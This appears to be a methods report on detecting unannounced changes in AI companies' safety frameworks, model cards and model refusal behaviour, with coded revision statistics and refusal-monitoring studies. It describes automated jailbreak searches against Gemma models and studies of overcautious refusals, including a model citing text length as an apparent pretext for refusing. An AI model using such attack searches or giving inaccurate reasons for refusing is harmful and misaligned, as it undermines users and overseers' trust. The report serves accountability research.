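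Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The last of these matters most here, because a card written before release can't show how a safeguard works in practice. But the index covers much more than safeguards, so a company's overall score doesn't measure how much it discloses about them.

How much an omission reveals depends on how reliably the company would have mentioned the safeguard if it still existed. Suppose that Larkfield's last card described a filter for requests about explosives, and its new card doesn't. Before reading the new card, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield has removed the filter. Let *p* be the probability that Larkfield would mention the filter if it had kept it, and assume that it would never mention a filter it had removed. The probability of removal, given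 the omission, is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *p*))

If Larkfield mentions its filters only 40% of the time, the omission raises the probability of removal from 20% to 29%. If it mentions them 95% of the time, the probability rises to 83%.

The investigator can estimate *p* from Larkfield's earlier cards. A filter's absence is much more suspicious if the filter appeared under the same heading in six consecutive cards than if it appeared once in a footnote. If Larkfield has also reorganized the card or started publishing a separate risk report, the earlier cards are a poorer guide, and the investigator should check the other documents or ask the company before reporting that the filter is gone.

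## Comparing versions of a safety framework and counting unannounced changes

Safety frameworks suit version-by-version comparison better than cards do, because they consist largely of promises that stay in force until the company changes them. An investigator can look for each promise from the old version in the new one. Most companies also publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, so the investigator can check how many of the changes the company disclosed. Zhu did this for seven developers and reported the result as a silent revision rate.

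The seven companies' published versions form 19 consecutive pairs. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs in full. Five of the other seven pairs came with a redline.

### Turning two documents into a list of changes

The coder starts by splitting the old version into commitments. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company or one of its named officers, and if it promises something or describes a standing practice. "We will test every model", "we may consult outside experts" and "we test every model" all count, but definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not. The old versions contained between 17 commitments (the South Korean company Naver) and 73 (Anthropic's first version).

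For each commitment in the old version, the coder looks for the passage in the new version on the same subject, even if the section number or wording has changed. The coder then records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A commitment counts as relocated if it now appears only in another company document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. Finally, the coder records commitments in the new version that have no predecessor as added.

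A commitment counts as kept if the company reworded it without affecting any of Zhu's six dimensions of material change. Suppose Larkfield promises that before each release an outside laboratory will test its models for help with biological weapons, and that if a model passes half the tests, Larkfield will delay the release and publish the results. Each of these edits would be material:

| Dimension | Edit |
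|---|---|
| Scope | The laboratory tests only Larkfield's largest model |
| Threshold or trigger | The delay applies at 70% instead of half |
| Actor | Larkfield's own staff run the tests |
| Strength of the obligation | "Will test" becomes "may test" |
| Disclosure | Larkfield sends the results to its board instead of publishing them |
| Consequence | Larkfield adds a warning instead of delaying the release |

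All six edits weaken the commitment, and the reverse edits would strengthen it. If a company makes both kinds of edit to the same commitment, Zhu counts it as weakened and flags it as mixed.

Zhu ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". For lists, the introductory wording determines whether deleting an item is material. If Larkfield tests for "risks including biological and chemical weapons", deleting chemical weapons is material, but if the list begins with "such as", its items are only illustrations and the deletion doesn't count. Lawyers draft with this distinction in mind, but people who write company policies may not, so a purely stylistic choice will sometimes determine whether a deletion counts as material.

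### Deciding whether the company announced a change

For each material change, the coder asks whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. That account includes changelogs, redlines, announcement posts and any passage in the framework that describes the revision, but not posts by employees in a personal capacity.

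Many changes are only partly announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, but in the February 2026 version it promises one at least every twelve months. Microsoft describes this in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu codes the change as partly announced because the entry discloses that the timing changed, but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

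Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision. Of these, the company announced *A*, partly announced *P* and left *S* silent, so that *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. Partly announced changes count as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient rate.

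strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 = 0.67

lenient rate = 27 / 86 = 0.31

A reader of Anthropic's account would therefore have learned of about a third of the changes, seen hints of another third, and missed the rest.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework and found that nine did not change materially. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened four. It also added 26 commitments.

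Under Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that reached a certain level of capability required matching safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. In version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

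The new version also introduces Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. Five of the older commitments show how Zhu applied the codes:

| Commitment in version 2.2 | What happened to it | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model needs stronger security than Anthropic has | Replaced by promises to delay in particular competitive situations | Announced |
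| Delete a model's weights if necessary for security | Removed | Announced |
| Assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of improvements | Replaced by the schedule for Risk Reports | Partly announced |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
| Plan independent checks of the security program | Moved to the Frontier Compliance Framework in more general terms | Silent |

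Zhu's coding of the change about deleting weights is generous to Anthropic. Anthropic didn't mention this change in its announcement, but wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded the change as partly announced, then decided that this phrase identified the type of commitment and the direction of the change. Another careful reader could disagree.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to use its changelog to record the differences between versions. The changelog's entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one that describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and one that links to the announcement.

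Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, point out that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. They also found that Anthropic had dropped its lower threshold for automated AI research, which a model would have reached by fully replacing an entry-level researcher. At that threshold, Anthropic had committed to making an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

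Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favorably. Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place, and the old policy had allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't adopt equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. The count of 56 weakened, removed or relocated commitments doesn't show whether their judgment is right.

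Comparing the texts also shows that Anthropic began to loosen its pause commitment in October 2024, sixteen months before the February 2026 date that someone would infer from the announcements alone. In version 1.0, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't comply with its safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead allowed the company to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if it couldn't implement the required safeguards immediately. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account that identified this change. In the changelog, Anthropic described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

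### Results for the eight revisions with an account

Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account from the company:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
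| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Anthropic and Meta made 246 of the 392 changes, so they strongly influence the combined rates. But giving each revision equal weight barely changes the strict rate, which becomes 0.66.

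Naver's figures are less reliable than the others. Its 2024 framework is publicly available in English only as a summary, so some of the commitments that look new in version 2.0 may already have been in the full 2024 text.

Changelogs that listed individual changes did somewhat better than prose accounts (0.61 against 0.70), but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. Length didn't seem to help much either. Revisions whose accounts had more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but Microsoft listed six items and had the highest rate.

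#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a beta version from December 2023. It closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a less demanding research category, stopped covering persuasion in the framework, and listed these decisions in its changelog. The change on persuasion drew the most immediate attention, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported it the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

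OpenAI also announced that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. Its conditions included publicly acknowledging the adjustment and remaining more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's 12-item changelog omits a change to its commitment on outside testing. In the beta version, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", with no mention of governments. Zhu first coded the old commitment as removed, then as weakened because the new clause partly replaces it.

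The changelog also omits a footnote about models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model it has judged below its High threshold. Under the footnote, these models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

When the framework came out, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the changelog was incomplete and that people shouldn't rely on it. This supports Zhu's finding because thezvi read the documents well before the study existed.

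Of the 32 old commitments that OpenAI materially changed, Zhu coded 30 as weakened, removed or relocated. A framework can still improve overall when many of its commitments become weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, though still inadequate, and praised its more sensible structure and its coverage of misaligned models used inside the company.

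#### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's version 2.0 set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" instead and drops the factor of two. If a model made AI research advance 2.2 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, an outsider could argue under the old wording that it had crossed the threshold. With the new wording, DeepMind could choose a different period for comparison or decide that a larger acceleration was necessary.

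The old threshold also covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research in this way, whereas the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu codes the change as partly announced because DeepMind identified the type of provision but suggested that it had only become more precise.

DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1, has the lowest strict rate of the eight. It strengthened ten old commitments and weakened six. DeepMind fully announced eight of the changes that strengthened commitments but none of those that weakened them.

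#### Meta

Meta announced a weaker rule in plain terms in its 2026 revision. The changelog records that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

But the difference is smaller than the labels make it look. The old rule already required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one allows external deployment only with strong additional evidence that the safeguards achieve this and can withstand attacks. Zhu therefore counts the change as weakened but flags it as mixed. Meta also added 57 commitments in this revision, more than any other company added in a single revision.

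#### xAI

xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. The silent revision rate is undefined in such cases, so the combined figures leave out xAI's 88 material changes. If they counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 0.64 to 0.71 and the lenient rate from 0.30 to 0.43. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how complete the existing accounts are, but it means that a company can avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

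One of the commitments xAI dropped was unusually easy to check. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Half is not a demanding limit, but an outsider could run the test to see whether a model met it. The June 2026 version replaces this limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

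#### Redlines

Of the seven companies, only Anthropic has published redlines, and it did so for five revisions. Since a redline shows every edit, Zhu assigns these revisions an unannounced-change rate of zero without tracing them. To test that assumption, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline.

Anthropic also described that revision in prose, explaining two clarifications that it said didn't significantly change the policy's substance and mentioning "smaller edits for style and clarity" elsewhere. Without the redline, two of the five material changes would have been silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. The change that would have been silent on both readings affected which of Anthropic's internal models a Risk Report must cover.

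Readers still have to interpret a redline themselves. This one marks 15 passages, six of which are purely editorial. That is manageable, but a redline of version 3.0 would have marked nearly the whole document. Anthropic didn't publish one for that revision, so readers had to compare the two versions to find the 86 changes.

### Whether companies announce weakened commitments less often

Across all 12 pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). The share stays between 67% and 78% when leaving out any one company, and excluding the mixed changes lowers it only to 70%.

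The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments and excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If additions are included, 48% of material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Some additions give a company more discretion, so they can't all count as improvements. Even so, the 75% figure doesn't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

In the eight revisions with an account of the changes, companies announced strengthened commitments more often than weakened, removed or relocated ones. On the strict reading, 130 of the 187 weakened, removed or relocated commitments were unannounced (70%), compared with 28 of the 54 strengthened ones (52%). A standard test that assumes each change is independent gives a probability of 0.022 for a difference at least this large arising by chance. But one person may have written the whole changelog for a revision,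 so the real evidence is weaker.

The gap had the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If the gap were equally likely to go either way in each revision, it would go this way in seven or more of them about 3.5% of the time. But several of these comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI strengthened only two old commitments, and Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened four each.

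A single revision, DeepMind's version 3.1, also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the figures are 124 of 181 (69%) for weakened, removed or relocated commitments and 26 of 44 (59%) for strengthened ones. The gap falls from 18 percentage points to nine, which chance could easily produce.

On the lenient reading, which counts any mention of a change as an announcement, the gap almost disappears. Companies said nothing about 33% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 30% of those that strengthened one (*p* = 0.74). But when they weakened a commitment, they were more likely to describe the change too vaguely for a reader to know its direction. Microsoft's "adjusting" is a typical example.

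### How much the rates depend on the coding

A coder who splits one promise into three will count three silent changes where another coder would count one. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, which grouped the 392 changes into 170 units. The strict rate fell to 0.49 and the lenient rate to 0.20.

These rates are lower partly because the counting rule is lenient. If Larkfield makes five material changes in one section and announces only one, the whole section counts as announced. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 0.58. The finding that a large share of changes is hard to identify therefore holds however finely the coder divides the text, though the exact figure varies.

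The coding is a more serious concern because Zhu was the only human who did any of it. A Claude model produced the first set of 710 rows. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. The same model then coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the earlier decisions.

The re-examination and a further review lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64. But the lenient rate fell from 0.53 to 0.30, mainly because Zhu moved about 80 changes from silent to partly announced. Without these checks, the study would have reported that companies left more than half of their material changes completely unmentioned. The lenient rate is much less certain than its confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.35 suggests, because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty in how the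 changes were coded.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. Both announcement scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models disagreed with Zhu's codes on about 24% of the announcement decisions, compared with about 59% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.24/0.59, or about 0.59.

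Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and the direction gap on the strict reading depends on that distinction. The overall strict rate varied less between coders, at 0.52 and 0.55 for the sample under the two models' codes and 0.58 under Zhu's.

All the AI coders were Claude models, and 165 of the 392 changes were Anthropic's, so the concern about Lin and colleagues' use of Claude to label prompts applies here too. Having two people code the 50-row sample independently, without seeing Zhu's decisions, would be a much better check. Zhu has released the materials they would need.

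The rate also weights every change equally, so abandoning a commitment to pause counts the same as holding a review meeting once a year instead of twice. Changes to what a company must do after a bad test result had a lower strict rate (0.53) than changes to governance (0.78). Zhu did not test this difference, but it suggests that companies may be somewhat better at announcing the changes that matter most.

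### Comparison with scoring whole frameworks

Another way to track frameworks is to grade each version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

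These scores measure how much a framework contains, which the silent revision rate doesn't. A company with a very weak framework could have a lower silent revision rate than one with an excellent framework if it described its revisions better. The weights that Stelling and colleagues give their criteria also reflect importance. But the middle of their scale has only the steps 25%, 50% and 75%, so a company can weaken a commitment without changing its score. Edits outside the 65 criteria don't affect the score either.

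DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions. DeepMind replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy), but now wrote that it "may" do so if monitoring showed a need. xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

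The studies disagree about which passage in the newer version corresponds to xAI's earlier promise of outside testing. Stelling and colleagues compared the promise with a new sentence saying that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Zhu treats that sentence as a separate commitment about disclosure and matches the promise to another passage. Both methods show a weaker commitment, but a mistaken match could make a company appear to have replaced one promise with an unrelated one.

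Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues to calibrate the coding, so the two studies' agreement on DeepMind and xAI isn't independent confirmation. It is still useful that human researchers had already identified several of the same changes.

Stelling and colleagues present Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a transparent revision because Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping its pause commitment. Zhu found that 58 of the 86 changes in that version were silent or only partly announced. Each study is right about what it examined, since Anthropic explained its most important decision in detail but did not list the many smaller changes that came with it.

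### Two explanations that don't require intent

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organizations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite signs of danger. In a large organization, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. In the case of a safety framework, the people writing the changelog would record the changes they meant to make, such as making the security rules "less prescriptive", but might not notice that a dozen separate promises became weaker as a result.

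Structural secrecy can explain why so many changes are only partly announced, but not why companies would describe weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Zhu thinks decoupling explains this pattern better. According to this theory, an organization maintains a formal structure that outsiders approve of while its actual work follows other needs, so it would tend to present what it adds more prominently than what it loosens.

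The evidence for preferring decoupling is weak because it depends on the direction gap, which shrinks by half when one revision is excluded and nearly disappears under the lenient reading. Companies also did not fully announce 62% of the commitments they added, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort to publicize good news and hide bad news.

Even a large and reliable gap wouldn't show that a company deliberately concealed changes. The people who write a changelog may describe a new kind of report first because they spent months designing it. A new report also has its own name and section, whereas a deleted sentence leaves nothing in the new document to remind anyone to mention it. To show intent, an investigator would need evidence of what staff knew and decided, such as an internal draft of the changelog that listed the change before someone deleted that entry.

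## Testing whether the model's behavior changed as well

Several rules against encouraging dependence on Claude disappeared from Anthropic's published prompt in September 2026. The archive couldn't show whether users had lost any protection, but a tester could check by sending Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the same messages from lonely users and counting how often each model urged them to keep talking. If the counts were similar, the deletion probably made little difference.

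An apparent change in behavior needs the opposite check, because it may not reflect a policy decision. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet nobody detected them for weeks. Someone testing refusals during those weeks might have mistaken the effects of the bugs for a policy change.

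### What a safety instruction does inside a model

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) could give the impression that safety rules in a system prompt hardly matter. Usama and Chang ran 17 open models on 100 questions, first without a system prompt and then with each of 20 system prompts. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. For each layer, they scored how similar the numbers were with and without the prompt, from 0 to 1, and counted the layer as altered if the score fell below 0.95.

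In the 14 smaller models, prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, altered 50.3% of layers on average. Safety prompts altered 7.3% and nearly empty prompts such as "You are an AI" altered 4.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The safety prompts did change the smaller models' internal activations. A simple classifier could use the activations at any layer to identify which of five kinds of prompt was in use at least 85% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this helps explain why users can get around the instructions.

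But the study didn't measure refusals of harmful requests. Its questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so a rule against helping with hacking never applied. The prompt "You have no restrictions" also altered almost the same layers as the prompts that told the model to refuse, so researchers couldn't use the measure to distinguish a safeguard from its opposite.

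Refusing may not require changes to many layers. Usama and Chang cite earlier research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. They found that models with more altered layers also varied their answers more, but they measured this by overlap in wording. That measure can hide the difference between helping and refusing, because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" overlap almost completely.

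In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 on self-harm, adding a system prompt greatly improved the responses. These tests are better evidence of how much a prompt can do, although they cover only one model and one subject. An investigator who finds an edited safety rule should therefore test the model on requests the rule covers.

### How AI Watchman measures refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. The researchers took 401 social issues from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public issues, added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and grouped all 421 into 52 categories.

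They chose about ten Wikipedia pages for each topic. Some pages served several topics, which left 3,121 different texts. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results, and made a Chinese copy with translation software.

AI Watchman sends each text, preceded by the words "repeat after me:", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This lets the tester control exactly what the model is asked to produce. AI Watchman also sends the texts weekly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that flags harmful content.

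Software then searches the responses for error codes and for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled the phrases by reading each model's first set of responses. From mid-August 2025, if a GPT model objected to the length of a text, the system sent the first 19,000 characters and counted a refusal only if the model declined again.

| System | Average refusal rate | Pages it refused in some runs but not others |
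|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |

GPT-4.1 refuses about 122 pages (3.9%) in a run, but 173 pages changed status at some point. A single run is therefore a poor guide to which pages GPT-4.1 refuses. DeepSeek's refusals are much more stable.

Low rates are expected for encyclopedia articles. The method is limited to detecting excessive caution on social issues, so a company could remove its safeguards against biological weapons without affecting these figures.

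### One announced change and two unannounced ones

OpenAI had said GPT-5 would refuse less than its earlier models, and AI Watchman did find a lower refusal rate. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models have a refusal rate of about 1.2%. Most of the measured drop could therefore come from GPT-5 refusing fewer texts because of their length, with little change in how it treats sensitive ones.

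The reasons given in refusals may not be the real ones, however. GPT-4.1's refusal to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China cited length, although the model repeated more than 380 longer articles. GPT-5 also tends to offer a summary, leave out graphic passages or stop partway, and AI Watchman doesn't count these responses as refusals. AI Watchman needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5, so an unannounced change in a model's wording could look like a fall in refusals.

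Dai and colleagues also found two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Each topic has only about ten pages, so four more refusals would account for the rise. If four pages switched from answered to refused and none switched back, chance alone would make all the switches go the same way one time in eight.

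The evidence on abortion is better. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for this category went from 0% to 20% because it declined two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It objected to "potentially dangerous procedural details" and to medical instructions or doses. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% shortly afterwards. Dai and colleagues then sent four of the requests another 100 times each:

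| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Answered | 75 |
| Skilled worker (a control) | Answered | 0 |

In the third row, the model usually refused a page that AI Watchman had recorded as answered, which shows that a single run can be misleading. The second row is evidence that the model's behavior changed. If its refusal rate for "Abortion" had always been 88%, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of three earlier runs in a row without a refusal. The reruns seem to have used GPT-4.1, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-5.

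Dai and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about whether the patterns are linked to current events, and that randomness or other system updates could explain them. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that lets people sue distributors of abortion medication, and news about ceasefire talks in Gaza coincided with the refusals on Israel. But both subjects are in the news so often that almost any change would coincide with some event.

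### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests in a category and an investigator wants to notice if the rate doubles to 4%. The investigator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching the increase (80% power). The number of independent requests needed in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

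where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests before the change and as many after it.

An average AI Watchman category has about 60 texts. With 60 requests per period, the investigator would detect the doubling less than 10% of the time. Even an increase from no refusals to five wouldn't quite be significant (*p* = 0.057 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). By the formula above, the rate would have to rise from 2% to about 16% for an 80% chance of detection, and the formula understates the increase needed when numbers are this small.

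Sending each of the 60 texts 19 times would produce 1,140 requests, but they wouldn't be independent. Even a hundred refusals of "History of abortion", though strong evidence about that page, are weak evidence about other pages on abortion. Repeats can establish that the model now treats these 60 texts differently, but a claim about the whole subject needs more texts. Repeats are also expensive. One GPT-5 run cost Dai and colleagues $150 to $210, so 19 runs would cost roughly $2,900 to $4,000 every two weeks.

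The full set of 3,121 texts is large enough to detect a doubling of the overall refusal rate, but a sharp change in one subject can have little effect on that rate. If GPT-5 started refusing ten pages on abortion, its overall rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) likewise reports that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal regressions that don't show up in overall scores.

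### False alarms from testing 52 categories

Testing every category separately is likely to produce false alarms. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 tests will produce 2.6 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, if the categories vary independently. Comparing each run with the previous one for a year would produce about 65 false alarms per model.

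The Holm correction reduces this risk. The investigator sorts the *p*-values and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/52, or about 0.001. If it is, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/51, and so on until one misses its threshold. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% at the first threshold would require about 2,500 independent requests per period instead of 1,140.

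*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how much these corrections can change a conclusion. Facchini asked GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. The study made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them a year later with identical prompts and the same dated model name.

In 2025 the model gave founders with French names noticeably more money than those with White American names, and by 2026 the difference had vanished. If the 5,400 requests are treated as independent, this change is highly significant (*p* < 0.001 even after correction). But the requests used only 36 names, six of them French, and the model might have reacted to something about those particular names. When Facchini analyzed the results by name, the *p*-value was 0.015, or 0.131 after the Holm correction for nine comparisons.

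None of the nine differences changed significantly on this stricter analysis, but a single test of all nine together did find a change (*p* = 0.005). Facchini can therefore say that the model's pattern of bias shifted, but not which biases changed. A similar test across all 52 categories could show whether a company's refusals had changed before anyone tried to identify the categories in which they did.

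Facchini also repeated the test after five weeks to measure short-term variation. The treatment of French names changed about four times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but the treatment of female founders changed by the same amount over both periods. Refusal tests also need a short-term repeat as a baseline.

An investigator can also use the 52 categories only to find leads, then test the most suspicious one with new requests. This follow-up test needs no correction for the other 51 categories, because the investigator chose the category before collecting the new data. The reruns on abortion followed this approach, but they were of limited use without 100-run results from before the change.

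### What open weights add

By the time an investigator wants such a baseline, the old model may no longer be available. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI plans to shut that version down on 14 January 2027. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and test the old and new versions on the same day, with the same requests and grader.

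*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested whether behavior changed across four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Mitra used an automated search to look for requests that would get a harmful answer, and a small language model to judge the answers. The search was run three times per model, each time from a different random starting point (seed).

| Model | Harmful answers after the search | Answers that weren't refusals | Harmful answers without the search |
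|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 33.9% | 4.6% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds. Gemma 2's results ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so its average is very uncertain. Every Gemma 3 result was higher than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 result. But when comparing two models, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so even perfect separation gives a *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

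The last column, which comes from sending each model 400 harmful requests once without the search, offers some additional support. The difference between 5.2% and 11.3% would have a *p*-value of about 0.002 if the requests were independent, but many are probably related. The judge is a bigger concern, because a larger model agreed on only 34 of the 46 answers (74%) that the small judge model had labeled harmful.

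Gemma 3 was probably easier to misuse than Gemma 2, but the comparison doesn't show why. Gemma 3 was larger and was the first Gemma model to accept images, and Google may have changed its training in other ways.

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even though many of those answers were harmless. This made the success rates two to three times as high. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, and recommends looking at both refusals and how harmful the answers are. If refusals fall and harmful answers don't rise, the company may have made its model less overcautious without weakening protection.

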